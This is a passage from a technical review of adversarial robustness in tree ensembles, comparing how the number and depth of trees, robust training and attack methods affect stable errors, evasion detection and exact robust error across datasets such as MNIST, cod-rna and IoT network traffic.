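The rate of consistent misclassification is the test error multiplied by the share of errors that are stable. It is 23.9% × 9.2% = 2.2% for the smallest forest and 3.5% × 2.9% = 0.1% for the forest of 50 trees with a depth limit of 25. If the larger forest's errors were as stable as the smallest forest's, its rate would be 3.5% × 9.2%, or about 0.3%. Most of the fall from 2.2% to 0.1% therefore comes from the larger forest making fewer errors, and the rest comes from a smaller share of its errors being stable.

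The second factor is imprecise because 0.1% is rounded. The actual count could be anywhere from 5 to 15 images, so the stable share of errors is between 1.4% and 4.3%. Even 4.3% is less than half of the smallest forest's 9.2%.

More trees and more depth seem to reduce consistent misclassification in different ways. In a forest of 5 trees with a depth limit of 5, raising either the depth limit or the number of trees to 25 lowers consistent misclassification to 0.5%. The deeper forest improves mainly because its error rate falls from 23.9% to 8.7%. The forest with more trees still gets 14.4% wrong, but its errors are much less stable.

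Errors became less stable, while the stability of correct answers rose from 24% to about 45%. Errors may have become less stable because a larger forest corrects those that a crude model makes over wide areas. The remaining errors would then be on ambiguous images, where the vote is close and easy to overturn in either direction.

These results cover one perturbation size and one kind of ensemble. Consistent misclassification cannot become more common as epsilon grows, because the changes allowed by a larger epsilon include all those allowed by a smaller one. At an epsilon of zero, every error is stable. If thresholds right next to black explain why these forests are so fragile, they may also explain why so few errors are stable. In that case, many more errors could remain under changes of less than half a brightness step.

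Ranzato and Zanella don't report the share of MNIST images that boosted models consistently misclassify, and it could be much higher. Their boosted model with 50 trees of depth 10 is wrong on 4.4% of images and keeps 98% of its correct answers under every one-step change. If its errors were half as stable as its correct answers, it would consistently misclassify about 2% of all images, almost as many as the smallest forest does.

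### Sensor readings

On the Sensorless data, the share of inputs that stay wrong under every small change never exceeds 0.8%. Ranzato and Zanella leave this share out of their table, but subtracting robustness from stability gives it to within about 0.1 percentage points. For forests of depth 5, it is 0.2% with 20 trees, 0.3% with 25, 0.5% with 30 and 0.8% with 35. The test error stays near 10% throughout, so the share of errors that are stable rises from about 2% to about 8%.

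On the sensor data, adding trees of depth 5 increased consistent misclassification. Robustness also rose, and both increases may have the same cause, since averaging over more trees makes the vote around an input more stable whether the majority is right or wrong. On MNIST, extra trees also removed many errors, which outweighed this effect, but the depth-5 forests on the sensor data made about as many errors regardless of the number of trees. This trend comes from one forest of each size, so it needs repeating. The deeper forests had a test error of at most 0.4%, and their rate of consistent misclassification was zero to one decimal place.

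For boosted models of depth 5, the share of inputs that stayed wrong under every small change fell from about 0.5% with 15 trees to 0.2% with 30, while the test error fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. These figures are too coarse to show whether the errors became less stable. They suggest that a boosted model's errors are about as stable as its correct answers, since roughly 13–17% of the errors were stable, compared with 14–19% of the correct answers. In the forests of depth 5, the errors were far less stable than the correct answers.

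### Trees trained for stability

Later work has not settled how the share of consistently misclassified inputs depends on model size. *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2021) trained trees to maximise a score weighted 90% on accuracy and 10% on stability, but it used only one model size per dataset. The share is again stability minus robustness.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Model | Test error | Consistent misclassification | Stable share of errors |
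|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequences | 2.5% of range | 1 tree | 4.4% | 1.6% | 36% |
| Diabetes | 5% | 1 tree | 24.0% | 9.7% | 40% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 30% | 1 tree | 2.1% | 0.9% | 43% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 30% | 1 tree | 1.9% | 0.6% | 32% |
| Clothing images | 10% | 50 trees | 13.6% | 2.1% | 15% |

These errors are much more stable than those of the ordinary MNIST forests, even though the perturbations are larger. This may be partly because the training score rewards stability whether or not the answer is right. On the clothing images, an ordinary forest had the same accuracy but a stability of 0.0%, so it had almost no consistent misclassification. Training for stability raised robustness by 44.8 points and consistent misclassification by 2.1 points.

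An error that is stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another. In *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023) computed the same four shares for digit and character images under lighting changes combined with rotation, scaling or shifting. Even ensembles trained on similarly altered images were not robust to these changes.

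### Stability as a condition for answering

Neural networks trained to resist attacks also make stable errors. In *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy* (2022), Merkli, Bielik and colleagues warn that such errors create a false sense of safety. They train networks to be robust only where they are accurate, and let a network abstain when its prediction isn't robust.

The same rule would work badly for the smallest MNIST forest, which would answer 20% of the images and get 11% of those wrong. The forest with 50 trees and a depth limit of 25 would answer about 43% and get about 0.2% of those wrong.

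The rule also prevents an attacker from turning a correct answer into an accepted wrong one. Suppose an attacker has changed an input by at most epsilon, and the model answers only if the input it receives is stable for changes up to epsilon. The original input lies within that range, so the model must give it the same class. If the answer is wrong, the model was already wrong on the original. An attacker might still change a misclassified, unstable input into a stable one, so that the model gives the wrong answer instead of none. Under this rule, the model gives no answer for more than half of all digits.

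### Confident errors under attack

Low confidence is a warning sign that takes less computation to check. It works against attacks that make the smallest harmful change, because they move the input only just across the decision boundary, where the model's confidence is low. It can fail when an attack moves the input further past the boundary.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, measured model confidence on phoneme, a dataset with five features. Their ambiguity score is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted probability of one of two classes, so confidence is 1 minus half the score. Confidence averaged 99.2% on normal inputs and 66% on inputs altered by the smallest change that made the model wrong. When the attacker could change features by up to five times the median size of those smallest changes, confidence in the wrong class averaged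 99.6%. A detector that flags low confidence would then rate normal inputs as more suspicious, on average, than attacked ones. In the paper's image examples, XGBoost models were also extremely confident in wrong answers after changes that were still tiny.

The two kinds of ensemble compute probabilities differently, which may explain part of this. A boosted classifier typically passes its summed score through the logistic function, which turns a score of 1 into 73% and a score of 5 into 99.3%. A few leaves with large scores for the wrong class can therefore push that class's probability close to 100%. A forest averages its trees' probabilities, so it reaches 99% only if almost all of its trees strongly favour the wrong class.

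Devos and colleagues therefore look at which leaves an input reaches instead of how confident the model is. Even small ensembles have far more possible combinations of leaves than there are training examples. On housing data with eight features and 20,600 examples, XGBoost models with trees of depth up to 5 had 62,248 combinations with six trees, 173,826 with seven and 385,214 with eight. They hypothesize that attacks exploit combinations unlike any that the training data produced.

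The detector first records the leaves reached by every correctly classified training example. For a new input, it takes the examples with the same predicted class and finds the one that shares the most leaves with the input. The score is the number of trees in which the two reach different leaves:

OC-score(x) = min over examples z of Σₘ 1[leafₘ(x) ≠ leafₘ(z)].

If an ensemble has 50 trees and the closest example matches the input in 46 of them, the score is 4. A score above a chosen threshold marks the input as a likely attack. The score counts differences because, in a large ensemble, even a normal input can easily reach a combination of leaves that never occurred in training. Attacks moved inputs to far more new leaves than random changes of the same size to the same number of features did, although the gap was smaller on data with few features.

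A later version, *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023), separated attacks that leave the model unsure from attacks that make it confidently wrong. The table gives the probability, averaged over eight datasets, that each detector ranks a random attacked input above a random normal one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Detector | XGBoost, unsure | XGBoost, confident | Forest, unsure | Forest, confident |
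|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Combination of leaves | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Unusual features (local outlier factor) | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Low confidence is slightly better for detecting the weaker attacks, but only the combination of leaves works well for both kinds. Devos and colleagues used one number of trees per dataset, between 50 and 100, so their results don't show whether detection gets easier or harder as an ensemble grows.

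### Why these detectors can miss stable errors

An error can be stable because the wrong class leads by so much that no allowed change overturns it. The model is then confident, so a check for low confidence misses the error. An error can also be stable because no allowed change crosses an important threshold. The vote may then be close, and the check might catch it.

Neither trying nearby inputs nor searching the whole cube exactly can reveal a stable error, because the predicted class is the same everywhere in the cube.

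A detector that scores how unusual an input's combination of leaves is can miss stable errors for a different reason. If a badly written 4 looks like a 9, it may reach almost the same leaves as many real 9s in the training data and so get a low score. An error in a part of the input space with little training data could get a high score, but Devos and colleagues did not test this. They built their attacks from correctly classified inputs and treated all unmodified inputs as normal, so a detector could get a perfect result without flagging any stable errors.

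*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) uses exact verification to prepare a detector. The method searches the changes an attacker could make to each labelled example and stores every region in which the model gives the wrong class. The detector then flags new inputs that fall in or near those regions. The search skips examples that the model already misclassifies, so it stores only the parts of a wide region of stable errors that an attacker could reach from a correctly classified example.

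## Attack experiments with varying numbers of trees and depths

Exact searches take too long for many large ensembles, so much of the evidence on how size affects robustness comes from attacks. With ordinary training, adding boosted trees seems to make models more robust on digit images but less robust on some tabular data. Deeper boosted trees are mostly less robust, but a study of network traffic found far fewer successful attack patterns against forests with deeper trees.

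### The first trees of a boosting run

To measure the effect of extra trees, Chen and colleagues trained one XGBoost model per dataset and used its first k trees as a model of size k. The 20-tree and 200-tree versions therefore share the same depth, learning rate and first 20 trees. This removes the chance differences between separately trained models, but it is impossible to tell from a single run whether another would follow the same trend.

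These experiments used the same attack as before, which uses only the model's predicted class. The table gives the average change to the input the attack needed, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. The attack was run on up to 5,000 test inputs per dataset, skipping those the model already got wrong.

| Dataset | Depth | Numbers of trees | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 20, 100, 200 | 0.033, 0.065, 0.072 |
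| Web spam | 8 | 10, 50, 100 | 0.010, 0.023, 0.024 |
| Sensorless | 6 | 3, 15, 30 | 0.022, 0.023, 0.023 |
| Covtype (forest types) | 8 | 20, 100, 200 | 0.066, 0.060, 0.055 |
| Cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 4 | 20, 100, 200 | 0.057, 0.053, 0.052 |

On MNIST the average more than doubled, and most of the rise had come by 60 trees, when it was 0.057. On web spam it stopped rising at about 60 trees. Chen and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more robust on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The average moved in opposite directions on two medical datasets with only 100 inputs each. On breast cancer it rose from 0.215 with one tree to 0.241 with ten, and on diabetes it fell from 0.073 with ten trees to 0.060 with twenty.

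Part of the fall on covtype occurs because the average covers only correctly classified inputs. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 93.0% as trees were added, so the larger model's average includes many inputs that the smaller model got wrong. These inputs probably lie close to the boundary and pull the average down. Counting every misclassified input as a minimal perturbation of zero makes the two models comparable. The average over all inputs then falls from about 0.055 to 0.051, a drop of 6% instead of 17%. The same correction changes almost nothing on MNIST, because accuracy rose only from 96.6% to 98.0%.

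The attack's error is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues computed exact minimal perturbations for another ordinary MNIST model of depth 8, with 200 trees per class, and found an average of 0.014. If the model in the table was similar, the attack overstated its minimal perturbation about fivefold. The true value for 200 trees would then be lower than the 0.033 that the attack found for the first 20 trees, so robustness could have risen or fallen between 20 and 200 trees. The gap is larger for web spam, where the exact average for an ordinary model with 100 trees of depth 8 was 0.00076, less than a tenth of what the attack found for the first ten trees.

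The drops on covtype and cod-rna are somewhat easier to believe. If robustness actually rose there, the attack must have overshot by more on the small models than on the large ones, and one would expect the reverse. But the drops are small compared with the attack's error. On cod-rna with 80 trees, the attack needed 0.053 on average and the exact minimum was 0.034, an error almost four times the whole drop from 20 to 200 trees.

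Exact verification on Sensorless, however, showed that boosted models lost four to nine points of robustness to perturbations of size 0.01 between 15 and 30 trees. The average can still stay flat near 0.023 while more inputs fall below 0.01, if others move further from the boundary. The models also came from different boosting libraries, so the two results don't have to agree.

### Shallower trees on MNIST

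Chen and colleagues tested on MNIST whether shallower trees, which fit less noise, make a boosted model more robust. They attacked ordinary models with several depths and tree counts. All of these models, even those with the shallowest trees, misclassified images after much smaller changes than the attack needed against robustly trained models. With few trees, reducing the depth also lowered accuracy considerably.

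The appendix's heading, "Reducing Depth Does Not Improve Robustness", is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. With 200 trees of depth 8, the average change needed was 0.072 for the ordinary model and 0.373 for the robustly trained one. If a lower depth had doubled the first figure to 0.144, it would still be far below the second. The experiment therefore shows that reducing depth is no substitute for robust training on MNIST, but not whether a shallower ordinary model is somewhat more robust than a deeper one. The attack's error would make a moderate difference hard to detect.

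### Forests and boosted trees of equal size

Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary random forests, training each tree on half of the data and half of the features. To distinguish 2s from 6s, the forest and the boosted model each used 1,000 trees of depth 4. On each of the other two datasets, the two models had the same tree depth but different numbers of trees. The table gives the average change found by the attack, followed by the exact minimum.

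| Dataset | Forest | Boosted | Forest, attack and exact | Boosted, attack and exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 trees | 1,000 trees | 0.180, 0.121 | 0.168, 0.064 |
| Breast cancer | 60 trees | 4 trees | 0.297, 0.244 | 0.215, 0.201 |
| Diabetes | 60 trees | 20 trees | 0.093, 0.072 | 0.060, 0.047 |

On the digits, the two models look almost equally robust under the attack, with a difference of 7%, but the exact values show that fooling the forest takes nearly twice as large a change as fooling the other model. The forest's greater robustness came with lower accuracy, at 98.3% compared with 99.8%.

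This seems to conflict with Ranzato and Zanella's exact results on all ten digits, where boosted models withstood a change of one brightness step far more often than forests did. But most of those forests were much deeper, and their trees had to separate ten classes. The measures also differ. An average of 0.121, or about 31 brightness steps, is possible even if a sizeable minority of images fail after a single step. A forest of a thousand trees of depth 4 is also unusual, so the result is weak evidence about forests with default settings.

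### Boosted trees of depth 1 to 8

Andriushchenko and Hein provide the best numbers on how depth affects the robustness of ordinary boosted models, because they computed the exact robust test error in addition to attacking the models. They trained on eight two-class tasks, including sandals versus sneakers from Fashion-MNIST and two pairs of German traffic signs. The table gives the exact robust test error, with the number of trees in brackets for depths 2 to 8. The depth-1 models had up to 300 trees.

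| Task | Epsilon | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 98.5% | 81.0% (47) | 81.0% (78) | 84.7% (54) |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 54.5% | 44.8% (20) | 55.2% (18) | 83.1% (27) |
| Cod-rna | 0.025 | 42.8% | 37.0% (298) | 41.6% (150) | 49.0% (72) |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 85.4% | 88.5% (192) | 90.7% (72) | 92.6% (28) |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.9% | 100% (276) | 89.6% (79) | 95.1% (61) |
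| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 100% | 100% (268) | 99.8% (117) | 99.9% (64) |
| Signs: 100 and roadworks | 0.031 | 9.9% | 13.4% (234) | 6.0% (148) | 19.7% (38) |
| Signs: 30 and 70 | 0.031 | 53.7% | 29.4% (300) | 31.4% (148) | 40.0% (39) |

Increasing the depth from 4 to 8 raised the robust error on all eight tasks. Some increases were small, such as two out of 2,000 shoe images and five out of 137 breast cancer inputs, but on diabetes the error rose from 85 of 154 inputs to 128. Increasing the depth from 2 to 4 raised the error on four tasks, lowered it on three and left it unchanged on one.

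The exact error of 89.6% reported for digits 2 and 6 at depth 4 may be wrong. It equals the attack's result on the same model, whereas at depths 2 and 8 the attack fell 4.5 and 17 points short of the exact error. For cod-rna at depth 4, the paper's main table lists the attack's 37.6% as the exact error, while the appendix gives 41.6%, so the two kinds of figure were mixed up at least once. If that also happened for digits 2 and 6, the true error could be as high as 100%, and the rise at depth 8 might disappear.

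On several tasks the perturbation is too large to reveal an effect of model size, because nearly every input fails at every depth. On MNIST, this happens because of where the thresholds lie. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted them for the ordinary depth-4 models, and almost all are very close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of MNIST pixels have one of these two values, so a change of 0.3 can move most pixels across any threshold next to them. The plot also supports the earlier explanation of why MNIST forests fail after a change of one brightness step, although it covers boosted models rather than forests and doesn't show how many thresholds lie within a single step.

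Diabetes and cod-rna are more informative. On both, deeper trees made many more correct predictions fragile but barely changed accuracy on ordinary data. On diabetes, fragility rose from 32.5% at depth 4 to 61.0% at depth 8, while the ordinary error went from 22.7% to 22.1%. On cod-rna, fragility rose from 38.2% to 45.8%. This would be expected if deep trees fit noise in small leaves, especially on diabetes, where the classes overlap and the training set has only 614 examples.

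### Depth and number of trees changed together

Andriushchenko and Hein used a validation set to choose the number of trees for each depth, up to 300 at depth 2, 150 at depth 4 and 75 at depth 8. They therefore compared models that someone might reasonably train at each depth, not models that differ only in depth. The maximum total number of leaves also varies, from 1,200 at depth 2 to 19,200 at depth 8.

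On cod-rna, the drop from 150 trees to 72 probably didn't make the deeper model worse, because in Chen and colleagues' boosting run on the same data, models with fewer trees were if anything slightly harder to fool. On diabetes, the deeper model had more trees, 27 instead of 18. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that extra trees reduce robustness there too, so the additional trees may explain some of the rise from 55.2% to 83.1%.

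The traffic-sign results are the hardest to interpret. For these tasks the learning rate was 0.01, and the training method capped each leaf's score at 1, so a tree could change the total score by at most 0.01. Over 38 trees, the exponential loss could change a training example's weight by a factor of at most exp(0.38), or about 1.5. Each tree was therefore trained on nearly the same weighted data as the one before, and the ensemble probably behaved much like a single tree of depth 8. With 148 trees the factor can reach 4.4, so later trees can do much more to correct earlier ones.

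Consistent with this account, the depth-8 model for the 100 and roadworks signs misclassified 8.7% of the test images without any attack, compared with 0.9% at depth 4. This loss of accuracy accounts for more than half of the rise in robust error from 6.0% to 19.7%. Fragility, the difference between robust error and ordinary error, still roughly doubled, from 5.1% to 11.0%. A depth-8 model with 148 trees might have been both more accurate and less fragile.

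Depth 1 was worse than depth 2 on diabetes, cod-rna, breast cancer and one pair of signs (30 and 70). A sum of depth-one trees can't represent interactions between features, so its decision boundary might be poorly placed. The learning rate might also explain the difference, because Andriushchenko and Hein used a rate of 1 for their robust depth-one models and 0.2 or 0.01 for trees, and they may have used the higher rate for the ordinary depth-one models too. Underfitting alone doesn't explain the result on the signs, where the depth-one model had a lower ordinary error than the depth-two model (11.3% against 17.0%) but a much higher robust error.

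### Network traffic

Deeper trees made a forest more robust to attack in a network security experiment. Pashamokhtari (2023), in *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference*, studied a detector for nine household devices, such as cameras and light bulbs. Every minute, a forest predicts which device produced the traffic from 16 packet and byte counts. If its confidence is lower than usual for that device, the detector raises an alarm. The attacker makes a device send unwanted traffic to someone else and adds other traffic so that the counts still pass as normal.

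The experiment counts attack patterns. A pattern is a set of ranges for the 16 features within which the forest still recognises the device with enough confidence. Pashamokhtari first trained six forests with 50 to 300 trees of depth 10, and the number of trees made almost no difference to the number of patterns. Then came seven forests of 100 trees each, with these results for one category of attack:

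| Maximum depth | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns found | 37 | 33 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second category showed a similar decline. The design is clear because it changes only one of the two dimensions at a time. The result for the number of trees agrees with the exact experiments of Gerlach and colleagues on forests of 5 to 125 trees, and it fits the theory that a growing forest approaches a limit.

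To explain the effect of depth, Pashamokhtari suggests that each new level adds conditions on the same sample of the training data. This narrows the ranges in which an attack can succeed and makes them more likely to contradict the conditions from other trees. A new tree, by contrast, comes from a different sample, so its conditions are less likely to clash with the existing ones. The argument about depth is plausible, but the one about new trees is less convincing, because trees trained on similar data often place similar thresholds on the same features. A simpler explanation is that the attacker needs a share of the votes, which hardly changes once a forest has 50 trees.

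The restrictions on the attacker may explain why depth had the opposite effect here from its effect on most tabular data. An attacker can add traffic but can't remove packets the device has already sent, so each count can only go up. The attack is also large, often hundreds of packets in a minute, while the tabular experiments allow small changes in either direction. A shallow tree may recognise a light bulb without testing how much traffic it sends, in which case the leaf accepts any amount. A deeper tree is more likely to include such a test, which gives the leaf an upper limit that a flood of packets exceeds. Extra thresholds near normal traffic would help an attacker who makes tiny changes in any direction, but they don't help this one much.

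The detector may also have become stricter as the trees got deeper. It takes its confidence thresholds from the training data, which deeper trees usually fit more closely, so the forest's typical confidence rises. If each forest had its own thresholds, an attack on the deeper forests had to win a larger share of the votes. The stricter detector would then partly explain why there were fewer patterns, and it might also raise more false alarms.

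The number of patterns doesn't measure how hard they are to use. One pattern with wide ranges can be easier to use than 30 narrow ones, and a pattern close to a device's normal traffic takes less effort to reach than one far away. The search is also greedy, in that it goes through the trees in a given order, adds conditions from each tree where it can, and never returns to an earlier tree to try another path. Different orders produced different patterns in the same forest. Deeper trees offer more paths and more chances of a contradiction, so the search may miss patterns that exist, and finding none at depth 20 doesn't prove that the forest was safe.

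The same search found fewer patterns in a forest than in models trained with gradient boosting and AdaBoost. The forest also raised false alarms on 9% of normal traffic, compared with 0.1% for gradient boosting and 5% for AdaBoost. A detector that raises alarms more readily is harder to evade, so this comparison doesn't show that forests are more robust at an equal false alarm rate.

### Fraud, malware and intrusion detection

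Experiments on other security data show how much robustness can depend on settings besides model size. Gerlach and colleagues chose perturbation sizes that made a tuned forest misclassify about 10% of the inputs it had classified correctly. They then trained new ordinary forests and boosted models on the same datasets, choosing their settings, including depth and tree count, for accuracy both with and without an attack. The results come from exact verification.

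| Dataset | Perturbation size | Forest, no attack and attacked | Boosted, no attack and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 77%, 10% | 76%, 3% |
| Malware prediction | 0.007 | 58%, 41% | 56%, 45% |
| German Credit | 0.06 | 73%, 70% | 69%, 66% |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 85%, 84% | 81%, 81% |

On Adult and German Credit, the new forests lost only about 1% and 4% of their correct answers, instead of 10%. Tuning alone seems to have removed much of the weakness, although Gerlach and colleagues don't separate the effect of size from the effects of the other settings. On the fraud data, the new forest lost 87%, although it was tuned for the same goal. They don't explain this result. Two forests trained in the ordinary way on the same data can evidently differ greatly in robustness, and researchers who train one model of each size could easily mistake such a difference for an effect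 of size.

The more recent studies by Rajhans and Khawarev and by Zaro provide less evidence on this question because they keep the sizes fixed. However, Zaro trained each model five times on different samples of network traffic, and three times on a second collection of traffic. On the second collection, detection under attack also stayed above 99% for changes of up to 0.2. The repetition makes it unlikely that the robustness came from a lucky sample, and comparisons of size would also benefit from repeated training on different samples.

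### When the attack and the exact error disagree

An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, so it can rank two ensembles in the wrong order if it overestimates that perturbation more for one than for the other. Andriushchenko and Hein attacked the same models whose robustness they computed exactly, which gives a rare chance to check for this. Their cube attack repeatedly moves a random set of features, each to an end of its allowed range, and keeps the change if it lowers the score of the true class. For depths 2, 4 and 8, the table compares the exact share of test inputs that are misclassified or fragile with the share that the attack found.

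| Task | Attack | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Sandals and sneakers | 95.6%, 84.0%, 80.2% | 100%, 99.8%, 99.9% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 95.5%, 89.6%, 78.1% | 100%, 89.6%, 95.1% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 57.5%, 59.1%, 86.6% | 88.5%, 90.7%, 92.6% |

With the shoe classifier, almost every image was fragile at every tree depth, even though the attack results made the classifier look steadily more robust as the trees got deeper. The attack results were misleading in the other direction for the digits 1 and 5, where robustness seemed to collapse between depths 4 and 8 but the exact error rose by only two points.

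The attack also made more attempts against models with more trees, because it made 20 in every boosting round, starting each round from the best change found so far. For the shoes, that comes to 5,360 attempts against the model with 268 trees of depth 2, but only 1,280 against the model with 64 trees of depth 8. The deeper model may have looked stronger partly because the attack made fewer attempts against it. The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because on digits 1 and 5 the attack did best against the model with the fewest trees.

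Giving every model the same number of attempts would not fully solve the problem. Zaro used a search designed for trees, which takes one feature at a time, lists the thresholds within reach, and tries values on either side of them. In each pass, it checks at most 24 thresholds per feature, chosen at random if there are more. The limit did no harm in Zaro, where an exact search confirmed that the models were robust, but it could distort a comparison of ensemble sizes. If a feature has 20 thresholds within reach in a small ensemble and 240 in a larger one, each pass would check all of them in the small ensemble but only a tenth in the larger one.

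Even without the limit, a search that changes one feature at a time works less well on deeper trees. It is enough to find the worst input for depth-one trees, but with deeper trees a harmful change may require changing two features together, and the search can stop before it finds the pair. A deeper model can therefore appear more robust only because it is harder to search.

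## Size and depth when trees are trained to be robust

Ordinary training chooses each split by how well it separates the training examples, regardless of how close they are to the threshold. Robust training also takes those distances into account. This can change how the number and depth of trees affect robustness, because an extra tree or level does less harm if an attacker can't move inputs across its thresholds.

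### Scoring a split by its worst case

Chen and colleagues changed tree training to choose the split with the best worst-case score. For each candidate threshold, they find the training examples within epsilon of it, since only these can cross it. The worst-case score is the lowest the split can get when an attacker can place each of these examples on either side.

Suppose a node holds five examples of class plus and five of class minus, and the tree can choose between two tests:

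- The test x2 < 0.5 sends four minus and one plus to the left, and one minus and four plus to the right. All ten examples lie within epsilon of the threshold.
- The test x1 < 0.5 sends three minus and one plus to the left, and two minus and four plus to the right. Only one example, a minus on the left, lies within epsilon of the threshold.

Each plus counts as +1 and each minus as −1. Each side of a test contributes the square of its sum divided by its number of examples, and the test's score is the total for both sides. (In the first round of boosting, without regularisation, XGBoost's score for this node is half that total.) The test on x2 scores 9/5 + 9/5 = 3.6 and the test on x1 scores 4/4 + 4/6 = 1.67, so ordinary training picks x2.

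An exact worst case would have to consider every combination of moves. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases and take the lowest score:

| Test | No moves | All to the right | All to the left | Swap sides | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 < 0.5 | 3.60 | 0 | 0 | 3.60 | 0 |
| x1 < 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Robust training therefore picks x1. The test on x1 classifies seven of the ten examples correctly, one fewer than the test on x2, but six of those seven stay correct under every allowed change. An attacker can make the test on x2 fail on all ten.

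Checking only the four cases is a shortcut that can miss a worse one, such as moving only the negative examples when both classes lie near the threshold. Gerlach and colleagues report that GROOT, a method by Vos and Verwer, finds the exact best robust split at each node and is still fast. Treant, which they also tested, minimises a loss iteratively at each split and takes longer.

### Adding up the worst cases of all trees

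Robust splitting handles one node at a time, but Andriushchenko and Hein also take the earlier trees of a boosted model into account. For each training example, they find the most harmful leaf that an attacker can reach in each existing tree and add up the scores of these leaves. When training the next tree, they weight the example based on this total instead of the ordinary score. If the ordinary score favours the true class by 3 but the worst-case total favours it by only 0.5, the weight rises from exp(−3), or 0.05, to exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Examples that the model classifies correctly but that are easy to attack therefore keep influencing the training.

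The total is the simple certificate described earlier. It detects every real weakness, but it can also mark a stable example as fragile, because one tree's worst case may occur when x1 rises and another's when x1 falls.

Training on this bound also makes the bound more accurate. For an ordinary model of depth 8 on the cod-rna data, the exact robust error was 49.0% and the bound was 61.3%. For the robustly trained model, both were 21.1%. This is probably because robust training leaves fewer thresholds that a perturbation can cross, so most trees have only one reachable leaf and the bound overstates the error less.

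Andriushchenko and Hein prune each new tree so that adding it always lowers the bound on the robust training loss, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new inputs.

Robust training changes the trees' thresholds. In the robust model for the digits 2 and 6, trained for perturbations of 0.3, almost all thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of close to 0 or 1. An attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither can cross most of these thresholds.

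### Depth does less harm after robust training

With ordinary boosting, increasing tree depth from 4 to 8 raised the robust error on all eight of Andriushchenko and Hein's two-class tasks. The table gives the exact robust errors after robust training, at the same perturbation sizes.

| Task | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10.9% | 10.2% | 6.6% | 8.8% |
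| Diabetes | 31.8% | 36.4% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Cod-rna | 22.6% | 21.6% | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 9.2% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 10.8% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Signs: 100 and roadworks | 6.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 10.6% |
| Signs: 30 and 70 | 27.6% | 23.4% | 20.9% | 21.1% |

Depth 4 did better than depth 2 on every task, though on diabetes the difference was a single test input. Depth 8 did better than depth 4 on three tasks and worse on four. The two tied on diabetes, where going from depth 4 to depth 8 raised the ordinary model's robust error by 28 points.

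Much of the fall in robust error between depths 2 and 4 came from better ordinary accuracy. On six of the eight tasks, the fall in ordinary test error accounts for about half or more of the fall in robust error. On cod-rna it accounts for the entire fall, and fragility stayed at 14.4%.

Too few trees for such a low learning rate probably caused the large rise in robust error at depth 8 on the signs for 100 and roadworks, as in the ordinary models. The ordinary test error rose by 3.4 percentage points, from 2.6% to 6.0%, which is more than half of the increase in robust error.

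All these differences are small compared with the effect of robust training. On the digits 2 and 6, robust training cut the robust error at depth 8 from 95.1% to 3.0%, whereas increasing the robust models' depth from 2 to 8 cut it by only 1.8 points. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the choice of features, thresholds and leaf scores.

The effect of depth also depends on the type of robust training. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained models on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples altered by their cube attack. On diabetes, the robust error of these models rose from 38.3% at depth 2 to 46.8% at depth 4 and 77.9% at depth 8. On cod-rna it rose from 22.9% to 30.8%. As with the noisy copies of the vehicle-collision data, a deep tree can still have a wrong leaf where no altered copy lies, whereas the worst-case total covers the whole cube. On the digits 2 and 6, however,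 greater depth lowered the robust error from 17.5% to 11.7% even with this weaker method.

To classify all ten MNIST digits, Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees up to 30 deep. After 37 boosting rounds, with one tree per digit in each round, the robust error was 12.5% for perturbations of 0.3, and the ordinary error was 2.7%. They report improvements up to depth 30 but give no figures for intermediate depths. A model trained with Chen and colleagues' method, with 200 rounds and depth 8, had a robust error of 31.2%. Depth may explain some of this gap, but Andriushchenko and Hein's method also did better at equal depth on the two-class tasks.

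These trees had a depth limit of 30, but every leaf had to hold at least 100 training examples. The trees therefore used only a small fraction of the 2^30 leaves that the limit allows, and they didn't cut the input space into tiny boxes. A single mislabelled image couldn't get its own leaf, which removes one of the main ways deep trees become fragile.

### Why choosing one split at a time gets harder with depth

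An attacker can push a training example near the root's threshold to either side, so both branches have to classify it correctly. Each further threshold within the attacker's reach adds another branch, and if any leaf the example can reach is wrong, the attacker can make the tree misclassify it. If each test has a 10% chance of being within reach, an example can reach 1.1^d leaves on average in a tree of depth d, which is about 1.5 leaves at depth 4 and 6.7 at depth 20.

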